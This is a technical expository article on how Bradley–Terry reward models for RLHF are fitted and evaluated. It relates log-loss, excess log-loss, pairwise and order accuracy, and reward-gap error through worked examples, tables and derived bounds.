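# Log-loss, pairwise accuracy and reward error in Bradley–Terry reward models

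## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons and how its error is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models fit it to judgements, by people or other AI systems, about which of two responses is better. They then use it in place of the judges to improve a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit the reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry log-loss, but people mostly report its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Theorems tend to bound the log-loss or the error in the rewards themselves.

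Two reward models can have nearly equal accuracy and still lead to very different results when a language model is trained against them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, against each of 13 reward models, using a further model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. Two of the 13 ranked 82.8% and 82.6% of the same pairs correctly, but training against the first lowered the true reward by 1.945, while training against the second raised it by 0.390. These two models differed more on the public benchmark RewardBench 2, where they scored 46.7% and 69.0%. However, a second test does not always reveal such differences. With a larger language model, two other reward models had similar scores on both tests (85.0% and 84.4% on the pairs, 69.8% and 71.2% on RewardBench 2), yet the true reward rose by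 0.374 with one and 0.268 with the other. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had earlier found a similar pattern among ten reward models that differed only in how many training labels the experimenters had flipped. Higher accuracy generally went with better results, but models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

### Comparisons, and what the reward model is for

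A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is what a language model writes back. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so the literature also calls it a policy. The reference policy is the language model before it is optimised against the reward model. To get a preference label, a developer shows an annotator one prompt with two responses and records which response the annotator prefers. The responses may come from the reference policy or from other models. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use the term "comparison distribution" for how often each pair of responses appears in the data, regardless of which response is preferred.

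There are two common ways to use the finished reward model. Best-of-N leaves the policy alone: it draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. Only the order of the N scores matters. Reinforcement learning changes the policy π itself. In the standard form, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise

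average fitted reward − λ · KL(π ‖ reference policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and λ ≥ 0 sets how firmly the training holds the policy near its starting point. Here the sizes of the differences between rewards count as well as their order, because the algorithm trades reward against divergence.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the log-loss

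Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Each competitor i has a strength s(i) > 0, and i beats j with probability s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)). If the strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, the formula for two responses to the same prompt becomes

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

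The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, which equals the log-odds that y wins. Y's chance of winning is 50% at a gap of 0, 73.1% at 1, 88.1% at 2 and 99.3% at 5.

The Bradley–Terry model is less obviously suited to annotators than to football teams. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the assumptions it requires: every response has a fixed true reward, each annotator perceives that reward with a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's model, another classical model of comparisons. Some sets of preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fit no reward of this kind. Below, "true reward" means the Bradley–Terry reward,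 where one exists.

The fitting itself is simple. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe, the developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number r̂(x, y), the fitted reward. For each labelled pair the loss is

−log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)) = log(1 + e^(−(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)))).

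The loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. If the model scores both responses the same, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the chosen response leads by 5, the loss is 0.007, and if it trails by 5, the loss is 5.007. So when the model ranks a pair wrongly by a wide margin, the loss is about equal to that margin, while widening an already large margin on a correctly ranked pair reduces the loss by almost nothing. Most developers train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

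In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, whereas a team in a league plays many matches. Sun and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a public chatbot leaderboard, which ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With one comparison per response, N responses give only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N unrelated scores would take on the order of N log N. The fit can work only because the network computes the reward from the text, so one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses. For responses unlike any in the comparisons (usually called poor coverage), the fitted reward is an extrapolation.

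### Why only gaps count

Take any reward function and add a number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. In the gap between two responses c(x) cancels, so every preference probability stays as it was, and so does the log-loss. No amount of comparison data can distinguish r(x, y) from r(x, y) + c(x). The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. (Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses across prompts as well, which would tie these constants together and leave a single one.)

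The ambiguity in c(x) does no harm to either use of the reward model. Best-of-N returns the same response whatever c(x) is. In reinforcement learning, c(x) adds the same amount to the objective under every policy, so the best policy does not change. But a fitted reward of 3.2 is informative only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt. Software can fix the constant by convention. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, describes an optional term that keeps rewards centred, with a recommended weight of 0.01.

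This is why it makes sense to state errors in terms of gaps. For a pair (y, y′), write

- g = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) for the true gap, whose absolute size is the pair's margin,
- ĝ = r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) for the fitted gap,
- p = σ(g) and q = σ(ĝ) for the true and fitted probabilities that y wins.

### The measures of error

**Log-loss.** Let D be the comparison distribution and E_D the average over pairs from it. An annotator prefers y with probability p, so the expected loss is

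log-loss = E_D[ −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) ].

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

log-loss = E_D[ H(p) ] + E_D[ KL(p ‖ q) ],

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first part is the entropy of the labels, which is the uncertainty about an annotator's choice that remains even when p is known exactly. It does not depend on the reward model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities. It is never negative, and for a single pair it is zero only when q = p.

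**Excess log-loss.** The lowest log-loss that any predictor can reach on D is therefore E_D[H(p)], and

excess log-loss = log-loss − E_D[ H(p) ] = E_D[ KL(p ‖ q) ].

Pukdee and colleagues prove the split for any source of labels, where p is the probability that y wins. When no Bradley–Terry reward matches those probabilities, the formula still holds, but no reward model can bring the divergence to zero.

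In practice the entropy term is unknown, because estimating p directly for a pair would take many labels on that pair, and most pairs get only one. A held-out log-loss of 0.60 could therefore come from a nearly perfect model on hard comparisons or a poor model on easy ones. Comparing two reward models on the same comparisons is safer, because the entropy cancels, so the difference in their expected log-loss equals the difference in their excess log-loss.

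The divergence also grows without bound as the fitted probability of an outcome that does happen approaches zero. Sun and colleagues therefore cap the term log(p/q), and its counterpart for the other outcome, at a constant B. Their main theorem shows that this capped version of the excess log-loss goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the true reward is sufficiently smooth and that training fits a suitable network well enough.

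**Label accuracy** is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model prefers the response that the annotator preferred. With 1{…} equal to 1 when the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise,

label accuracy = E_D[ p · 1{ĝ > 0} + (1 − p) · 1{ĝ < 0} ],

where D is now whatever distribution the held-out pairs come from.

**Order accuracy** replaces the annotator with the true reward:

order accuracy = E_D[ 1{sign of ĝ = sign of g} ].

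Ordering error is one minus pairwise accuracy. Razin and colleagues count a tie in only one of the two rewards as a full error, while Sriraman and Block (2026) count it as half an error in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

Measuring order accuracy requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for human preferences. Experimenters work around this by using a strong reward model in place of the true reward and generating labels from it without noise, so label accuracy and order accuracy are the same. Shang and colleagues obtained their percentages this way.

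A reward model's measured accuracy depends as much on the distribution of test pairs as on the formula. Razin and colleagues, again with ArmoRM as the true reward, trained one reward model only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and another only on pairs sampled from the language model they were about to optimise. The first was more accurate on UltraFeedback pairs (76.2% against 63.0%) but less accurate on pairs from the language model (58.7% against 66.0%).

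**Gap error** is ĝ − g for a single pair, and

squared gap error = E_D[ (ĝ − g)² ].

Many theorems about best-of-N instead use the squared error of single rewards, the average of (r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))² over responses from the reference policy. To relate this to the gap error, fix a prompt and let d(y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y). If y and y′ are independent draws from the reference policy, the gap error is d(y) − d(y′), and its mean square is twice the variance of d. The squared error of single rewards is the variance of d plus the square of the mean of d. That mean depends on the arbitrary constant c(x), and if c(x) is chosen to make it zero, the mean squared gap error is exactly twice the squared error of single rewards.

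Sriraman and Block object to the squared error because it depends on scale. Doubling every fitted reward changes the squared error, even though best-of-N would return the same responses. Doubling also changes the log-loss, but not label accuracy or order accuracy.

### One pair, worked by hand

Suppose the true gap is 1. Then p = σ(1) = 0.731, and 73.1% of annotators prefer the better response. A model that has the gap exactly right pays −log 0.731 = 0.313 nats when the label goes the expected way and −log 0.269 = 1.313 nats when it does not. On average that makes

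0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 = 0.582 nats,

the entropy of the label and the least log-loss possible on this pair. The table gives the same calculation for other fitted gaps.

| Fitted gap | Fitted probability | Log-loss | Excess log-loss | Gap error | Label accuracy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 | 73.1% | right |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.083 | +1 | 73.1% | right |
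| 4 | 0.982 | 1.094 | 0.512 | +3 | 73.1% | right |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.671 | 0.089 | −0.9 | 73.1% | right |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.718 | 0.135 | −1.1 | 26.9% | wrong |

When the true reward gap between two responses is 1, a fitted gap of 4 ranks the pair correctly but has a higher expected log-loss than a coin flip's 0.693. Changing the fitted gap from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the ranking but adds only 0.046 nats. Fitted gaps of 2 and 0.1 have almost the same excess log-loss, though the first is double the true gap and the second is a tenth of it.

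When the true reward gap between two responses is 1, even a perfect model agrees with only 73.1% of the labels. Across a set of pairs, the maximum agreement depends on the sizes of the gaps. If the true gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a reward model with 100% order accuracy has a label accuracy of about 67.5%.

### Who reports which measure

Training software logs what it can compute from labelled pairs. Hugging Face's library records the loss, the label accuracy and the lowest, mean and highest fitted reward. Mintlify's *reward trainer* page, which documents the same tool, also lists a "margin", the average gap in fitted reward between chosen and rejected responses. Theorists usually reserve that word for the gap in true reward.

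Benchmarks report accuracy, sometimes in a stricter form with more than two candidates. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, one of the leading models reached 69.97% accuracy on pairs. Picking the best of four responses requires getting three comparisons right at once, and the strongest model did so only about 49.27% of the time.

| Where the measure appears | What it is | Distribution behind the average |
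|---|---|---|
| Theorems on fitting (Sun and colleagues) | Excess log-loss with a cap | Pairs like those in the training data |
| Theorems on best-of-N (Sriraman and Block) | Squared error, ordering error | Responses from the reference policy |
| Theorems on reinforcement learning (Razin and colleagues) | Order accuracy | Any stated distribution of pairs |
| Training logs (Hugging Face, Mintlify) | Log-loss, label accuracy, mean fitted gap | Training or evaluation pairs |
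| Benchmarks (*RMGAP*) | Accuracy on pairs, best-of-N accuracy | The benchmark's own prompts and responses |

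## What log-loss says about pairwise accuracy

If a reward model's excess log-loss is small, its label accuracy must be close to the highest possible, which is usually well below 100% because annotators disagree with one another. But a reward model can have the highest possible label accuracy and still have a worse log-loss than a model that predicts 50% for every comparison.

### The noise ceiling

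A reward model agrees with the labels most often if it picks the likelier winner of every pair. With p again the probability that annotators prefer y to y′, averaging over pairs gives the noise ceiling:

highest possible label accuracy = E_D[ max(p, 1 − p) ].

A model reaches the ceiling if it ranks every pair as the true reward does, however wrong its gaps are.

Sun and colleagues calculated the ceiling for responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. They assume an annotator ranks a pair correctly with probability σ(β × margin), where the margin is the gap between the two true rewards and β measures the annotator's skill. At β = 0 annotators guess, at β = 1 they follow the Bradley–Terry model, and as β grows their error rate approaches zero. The ceiling depends on the spread of β × margin across pairs.

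| Variance of the scaled gap | Standard deviation | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 84.3% |

(The paper gives 1, 2, 4 and 10 as variances of the single rewards, but the percentages are correct for the variance of the gap, which is twice as large.)

This is why a label accuracy of 75% means little by itself. It is less than three points below a perfect model's expected accuracy if the reward gaps have variance 4, but more than nine points below if they have variance 10. With variance 2, no model can average 75%, so such a score on a large test set would show that the gaps or the annotators differ from what the experimenter assumed. If the labels contain no noise, as when a strong reward model supplies them, 75% means that the model being tested misranks a quarter of the pairs.

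The ceiling rises when annotators are more skilled and when the two responses differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on how rewards are distributed, comparing responses to different prompts raises the share of correct labels because it widens the gaps in quality. More correct labels are useful for training, but on a test set, wider gaps raise a reward model's score even though the model has not changed. A perfect model scores 67.5% on the pairs in the top row of the table and 84.3% on those in the bottom row.

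Estimating the ceiling directly would require p for each pair, but a second label per pair is enough to bound it. Two annotators chosen independently agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on a share A of all pairs, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. So if annotators agree 70% of the time, the best possible reward model agrees with a single annotator between 70% and 81.6% of the time. The ceiling also depends on how the dataset combines its labels. When every true reward gap is 1, the ceiling is 73.1% for single labels and 82.2% for the majority vote of three annotators.

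### From excess log-loss to accuracy

If a model misranks a pair, its chance of agreeing with the label falls from max(p, 1 − p) to min(p, 1 − p), a loss of |2p − 1|. Therefore, leaving aside exact ties in the fitted reward,

noise ceiling − label accuracy = E_D[ |2p − 1| · 1{model misranks the pair} ].

Misranking a pair lowers expected accuracy less when the pair is close. The drop is 10 percentage points on a pair with p = 0.55, compared with 90 on a pair with p = 0.95.

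To connect this to the log-loss, take a pair with p above 1/2 that the model misranks, so that its fitted probability q is below 1/2. The excess log-loss on this pair is KL(p ‖ q), which shrinks as q moves up towards p. The cheapest way to misrank the pair is therefore to put q just below 1/2, where the excess is

KL(p ‖ 1/2) = log 2 − H(p).

As a function of p, this is zero at p = 1/2 and has zero slope there. Its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4. A function that starts flat at zero and curves upwards at least that fast must be at least 2(p − 1/2)². So for each misranked pair,

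excess log-loss ≥ (2p − 1)²/2.

The last step is to average over pairs. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

(noise ceiling − label accuracy)² ≤ E_D[ (2p − 1)² · 1{model misranks the pair} ] ≤ 2 × excess log-loss,

and taking square roots gives

accuracy lost relative to the ceiling ≤ √(2 × excess log-loss).

The square root makes this a weak guarantee. When every true gap is 1, a perfect model has a log-loss of 0.582 nats. An excess of 0.005 nats is less than 1% of that, but the bound still allows accuracy to be √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, or ten percentage points, below the ceiling. Guaranteeing accuracy within one point of the ceiling requires an excess of 0.00005 nats or less.

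The argument comes from the theory of classification. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a prediction changes sign, so practitioners minimise a smoother "surrogate" loss instead. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out what a small surrogate loss guarantees about mistakes. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever p differs from 1/2, predicting the less likely label always gives a higher expected loss than the best prediction. A convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it has a negative derivative at zero. The log-loss meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2. They also give an example of a convex loss that does not, which equals e^(−2t) for t ≤ 0 and e^(−t) for t > 0. Because of the kink at zero, the best score under this loss is exactly 0 whenever p lies between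 one third and two thirds, so the model could not learn which response is better even from unlimited data.

For any calibrated loss, Bartlett and colleagues give a formula for the best possible bound. If θ is the accuracy lost, the formula for the log-loss is

log 2 − H((1 + θ)/2) ≤ excess log-loss.

The square-root bound is a simplification of this, and for small losses the two hardly differ. At 0.005 nats both allow ten points.

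*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) gives the version for ranking. In bipartite ranking, each item is labelled positive or negative, and the aim is to score positive items above negative ones. Subtracting the scores of two items turns ranking into classifying pairs, and the accuracy lost is the same in both problems. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem then bounds the lost accuracy by √(2 × excess log-loss). Reward modelling starts from labelled pairs, so it can use the bound directly.

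Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the capped excess log-loss goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. If their cap B is at least 2, a misranked pair has a capped excess of at least (2p − 1)²/2, so the bound still applies and label accuracy approaches the noise ceiling under the same conditions. When no Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences, the excess never reaches zero, so neither does the bound on the gap between accuracy and the ceiling.

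### Where the bound is loose

Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better bound holds for all data. The worst case is easy to build in reward modelling. Suppose every true gap is 0.2 in size, so that p is about 0.55, and the fitted reward is the true reward multiplied by −0.001. This model ranks every pair backwards, so its order accuracy is zero. Its label accuracy is 45%, ten points below the ceiling of 55%, and its excess log-loss is just under 0.005 nats. The bound therefore limits how much label accuracy a model loses, but not how many pairs it misranks.

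How many pairs a model can misrank depends on the margins. The table shows the worst case at an excess log-loss of 0.005 nats, where all the excess comes from misranked pairs and each one adds as little as possible.

| True gaps | Noise ceiling | Most accuracy lost (percentage points) | Most pairs misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ±0.2 | 55.0% | 10.0 | 100% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 67.5% | 5.6 | 42% |
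| All ±1 | 73.1% | 2.1 | 4.5% |
| All ±3 | 95.3% | 0.9 | 1.0% |

The second row is closest to real data, since it mixes close pairs and clear ones. In that row, the model can misrank two pairs in five and still be less than six points below the ceiling, because annotators are nearly evenly split on the pairs it misranks. Whether these errors matter depends on what the developer wants. They do little harm if the aim is to choose the better of two responses, because the responses in these pairs are almost equal in quality.

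A general result by Bartlett and colleagues shows that if p is rarely close to 1/2, the accuracy lost falls faster than the square root of the excess log-loss. If all the margins exceed some minimum, it falls in proportion to the excess. With normally distributed gaps, which include many close pairs but no pile-up at zero, it falls as the 2/3 power of the excess. To cut the possible accuracy loss tenfold, the excess log-loss must fall a hundredfold under the basic bound, about 32-fold with normal gaps, and tenfold when no pair is close.

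The bound is also loose when the model misranks few pairs. Keeping track of their number in the averaging step gives

accuracy lost ≤ √(ordering error × 2 × excess log-loss).

If the excess log-loss is 0.1 nats, the basic bound allows pairwise accuracy to fall by up to 45 points. If the model misranks only 2% of pairs, the bound tightens to 6.3 points, and the actual drop is at most 2 points because each misranked pair can lose at most one correct label. The rest of the excess must come from pairs that the model ranks correctly but with reward gaps of the wrong size. These pairs can account for nearly all of the excess when the reward model's scale is wrong.

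To use any of these bounds, a developer needs the excess log-loss, and a held-out test gives only the log-loss itself. A cruder bound avoids the problem. Whenever the model ranks a pair against its label, it pays at least log 2, so

share of labels the model gets wrong ≤ log-loss / 0.693.

With a log-loss of 0.2, label accuracy must be at least 71%. With a log-loss of 0.582, the bound guarantees only 16%, which is less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The bound is therefore useful only when the labels have little noise.

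### Why accuracy does not limit log-loss

Suppose every true gap is +1 or −1, and a model triples all the true rewards. It ranks each pair correctly, so its label accuracy is at the ceiling of 73.1%. But its fitted gaps are now ±3, and its log-loss is

0.731 × log(1 + e^(−3)) + 0.269 × (3 + log(1 + e^(−3))) = 0.855 nats.

That log-loss is higher than the 0.693 of a coin flip and the 0.582 of a perfect model, even though no model ranks the pairs better.

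If the rewards are multiplied by c instead of 3, the log-loss is log(1 + e^(−c)) + 0.269c. It passes the coin-flip value of 0.693 at about c = 2.2, then rises without limit by roughly 0.27 nats for each further unit of c. As c shrinks towards zero, the log-loss approaches 0.693 from below. At c = 0.01 it would be almost the same as a coin flip's, but the model's accuracy would still be 73.1%. A model with the highest possible label accuracy can therefore have any log-loss from the minimum upwards.

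Training can produce this kind of error. Most pairs have only one label, and a large enough network can learn to match every training label, including those most annotators would disagree with. Once it does, multiplying all the rewards by a number above 1 lowers the loss on every training pair, so training favors ever larger gaps between rewards even though the annotators agree no more than before. On held-out pairs, the log-loss rises while the accuracy may stay the same. Sun and colleagues point to the same pattern in ordinary classification, where people widely use neural networks for their accuracy despite their overconfidence, a finding they credit to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues.

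A uniform scaling error is easy to fix if it is the model's only fault. Dividing the tripled rewards by 3 returns the log-loss to 0.582 without changing the ranking. A developer can estimate the right divisor by minimising the log-loss on a small held-out set. A single divisor cannot correct a model that exaggerates some reward gaps and understates others.

Some researchers measure overconfidence separately from accuracy. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, reports the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts pairs into bins by the fitted probability that one response wins, compares the average fitted probability in each bin with the share of pairs in which that response won, and averages the differences. For the tripled model, the better response has a fitted probability of 95.3% but wins 73.1% of the time, so the calibration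 error is 22 percentage points. A low calibration error alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has an error of zero, provided each pair is counted once in each order, as in *RewardUQ*.

Among real reward models, accuracy and calibration tend to improve together. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and benchmark accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both measures for three models on RewardBench. The baseline had an accuracy of 69.56% and a calibration error of 26.72%, while the best of the new models, which predict a probability for each of several quality grades, had 90.90% and 5.18%. These models differ in much more than the scale of their rewards, and a better model of preferences will usually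 rank more pairs correctly and give better probabilities. The correlation cannot show which of two equally accurate models is better calibrated, since one model's rewards may just be the other's multiplied by a positive constant.

### The case for caring only about order

Sun and colleagues argue that errors of scale do not matter much. A developer uses a reward model to find good responses, they say, so it is enough to learn the true reward up to an increasing transformation. They call a fitted reward order-consistent if

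(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

for any two distinct prompt–response pairs. If this holds throughout, then r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing function h. On the project page for the work, Sun, Shen and Ton compare this with sport. People who bet on a match need to know each team's chance of winning, but a developer with several responses to one prompt only needs to pick the best. Viewed this way, the Bradley–Terry log-loss asks for more than the task requires.

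The argument is correct for best-of-N, and its condition is stricter than necessary. Only responses to the same prompt have to be ordered correctly, so h could differ from prompt to prompt. The argument needs a qualification for reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. Tripling every reward has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight λ by 3, so a developer can undo it by tripling λ. But an increasing function that stretches some reward gaps and compresses others changes the trade-off between reward and divergence, and no single λ can undo this.

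There is also a step from perfect order to nearly perfect order that the argument does not justify. The function h exists only if the model ranks every pair correctly. A model with 95% order accuracy is not an increasing transformation of the true reward, and the 5% may include the very responses that best-of-N would select. (Small squared reward error would not settle this either, since small reward error and correct ordering do not imply each other.)

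A developer who only needs to rank responses correctly might not need the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier on single responses, labelled "chosen" or "rejected", and using its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, a probability that rises with the response's true reward. Suppose the opponents have true rewards of +2 and −2 equally often. A response with true reward 0 then wins 50% of its comparisons, and one with true reward 1 wins 61.1%. The difference in log-odds is 0.45, less than half the true gap of 1, but the order is right. This depends on both responses facing the same mix of opponents. Agarwal's main theorem covers a related setting, where losses are measured on single labelled items instead of pairs. If positive and negative items are equally common, the loss in ranking accuracy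 is at most 2√(2 × excess log-loss), twice the bound for pairs.

Sun and colleagues tested the classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, and existing reward models as annotators. They measured how much the true reward improved when each fitted model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as label noise increased, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So a reward model can be useful without being trained to predict the outcome of each comparison. However, best-of-N selection is the most favourable test for this argument, and the experiments do not show whether the same holds for reinforcement learning.

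### From agreement with labels to the true order

Nobody observes the true order, so a developer who wants order consistency has to aim for agreement with the labels. Sun and colleagues' Proposition 9 is meant to show that this works. (It is Proposition 3.3 in the shorter conference version, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*.) Let ξ be the probability that an annotator ranks a pair correctly, which rises with the margin and under the Bradley–Terry model equals σ(margin). The proposition assumes that

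- the model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 3/20,
- ξ is at least ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²) for at least a share 1 − κ of the pairs.

It concludes that

order accuracy ≥ 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

In the proof, the model disagrees with the labels on at most a fraction δε of all pairs. By Markov's inequality, the margins where the disagreement rate is at least ε contain at most a fraction δ of the pairs. At the other margins, the model mostly agrees with an annotator who is mostly right, which gives a lower bound on how often the model is right. The terms δ and κ allow for the margins where one of these conditions fails.

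The assumption about agreement requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels, since δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. The highest of the four noise ceilings that Sun and colleagues calculate is 84.3%, so on such data even the true reward would fail to meet the condition. They describe annotator error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic, which corresponds to ceilings between 62% and 95%, so the proposition can apply only towards the lower end of that range of error rates.

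The condition can hold even when the lower bound is too weak to be useful. For a given rate of disagreement d = δε, the best choice of δ and ε gives a lower bound of 1 − 4√d − κ. Even with κ = 0, this exceeds 50%, the order accuracy of random guessing, only if d is below 1/64, so the model must agree with more than 98.4% of the labels. At d = 1/64, ε is 0.0625, and for nearly every pair, annotators must choose the correct order at least 96.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that requires margins of about 3.3 or more.

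A simpler argument gives a much better result. On held-out data, if a model misranks a pair, it agrees with the label at most half the time, because annotators prefer the truly better response at least half the time. A model that misranks a share m of the pairs must therefore disagree with at least m/2 of the labels. Rearranging,

order accuracy ≥ 2 × label accuracy − 1.

A label accuracy of 85% guarantees an order accuracy of at least 70%. A label accuracy of 98.4% guarantees about 97%, whereas Proposition 9 guarantees only 50%. The best ordinal model reached a label accuracy of 90.90% on RewardBench. If the benchmark's labels favour the better response at least half the time, that model ranked at least 81.8% of the pairs correctly.

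The simple bound is still weak for noisy data, since a label accuracy of 73% guarantees an order accuracy of only 46%. Knowing the noise ceiling helps far more. Suppose that every true gap is ±1 and a model has a label accuracy of 70%. Proposition 9 does not apply, because 70% is below 85%. But the ceiling is 73.1%, so the model is only 3.1 points below it, and misranking a pair lowers the model's expected label accuracy on that pair by 46.2 points. The share of misranked pairs is therefore 3.1/46.2, or 6.7%, and the order accuracy is 93.3%. Nearly all of the model's disagreement with the labels comes from the annotators' noise. With noise-free labels, a label accuracy of 70% would mean that the model misranks 30% of the pairs.

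## What log-loss says about reward gaps on compared pairs

If a reward model's excess log-loss is zero, its fitted reward gaps equal the true gaps on essentially every compared pair. Perfect ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a model can rank every pair correctly and still have all its gaps wrong. When the excess is small but positive, the possible error depends on the size of the true gaps. If annotators are evenly split on a pair, even a moderate gap error raises the log-loss noticeably. If they agree 99.9% of the time, a fitted gap that is several units too large barely raises it.

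### How fast the fitted probabilities converge

Minimising the log-loss on a set of labels is maximum likelihood estimation, since it picks the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. The basic guarantee applies when a developer uses n labelled comparisons to choose among N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true reward. Let p and q again be the true and fitted probabilities that y wins.

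Take one wrong candidate, and divide the probability it gives to a label by the probability that the true reward gives to the same label. The average of the square root of this ratio is

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ 1 − (p − q)²/2 ≤ e^(−(p − q)²/2).

The labels are independent, so these averages multiply. Over all n pairs, the square root of the full likelihood ratio averages at most e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of (p − q)². Maximum likelihood can pick the wrong candidate only if its ratio reaches 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most e^(−S/2). This is below δ/N whenever S exceeds 2 log(N/δ). Adding up the chances for all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

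mean squared probability error ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on a bound of this form. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves the same log(N/δ)/n rate for a language model fitted directly to preferences, but leaves out constants that depend on the range of the rewards. These constants can be very large, as the conversions below show.

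With a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 1%, the root mean square error in the probabilities is at most 1.9 percentage points. With a trillion candidates, the bound rises only to 2.5 points, because it depends on the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. A neural network can represent infinitely many reward functions, so proofs replace N with a covering number, the number of functions needed to come close to every function in the class. For rewards that are linear in d features, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly proportional to d.

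The excess log-loss falls at a similar rate. A bound used in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) implies that the average excess on the training pairs is at most of order B log(N/δ)/n, where B is the largest possible gap. Doubling the reward range therefore at most doubles the number of comparisons needed for a given excess, up to logarithmic factors. The exponential factor appears only when one converts log-loss into gap error.

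### Converting through the probabilities

One way to convert goes through the preference probabilities. Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes is

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 2(p − q)²,

so the mean squared probability error is at most half the excess log-loss. The next step uses the slope of the sigmoid, σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. By the mean value theorem, p − q equals g − ĝ times the slope at some point between the two gaps. If neither gap is larger than B in size, that slope is at least σ′(B), and therefore

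squared gap error ≤ excess log-loss / (2σ′(B)²).

At B = 5 this multiplies the excess log-loss by about 11,300.

### The exact conversion

A direct argument gives a much smaller factor. If annotators prefer y with probability p, the expected log-loss at a fitted gap t is

log(1 + e^t) − pt.

Its slope in t is σ(t) − p, which is zero at the true gap, and its second derivative is σ′(t). Taylor's theorem around the true gap then gives an exact identity for each pair, which Zhang and colleagues state as a lemma:

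excess log-loss = ½ σ′(ξ)(ĝ − g)² for some ξ between g and ĝ.

The slope never exceeds 1/4, so the excess log-loss is at most one eighth of the squared gap error, however large the gaps are. In the other direction, if both gaps are at most B in size on every pair, averaging gives

squared gap error ≤ (2/σ′(B)) × excess log-loss.

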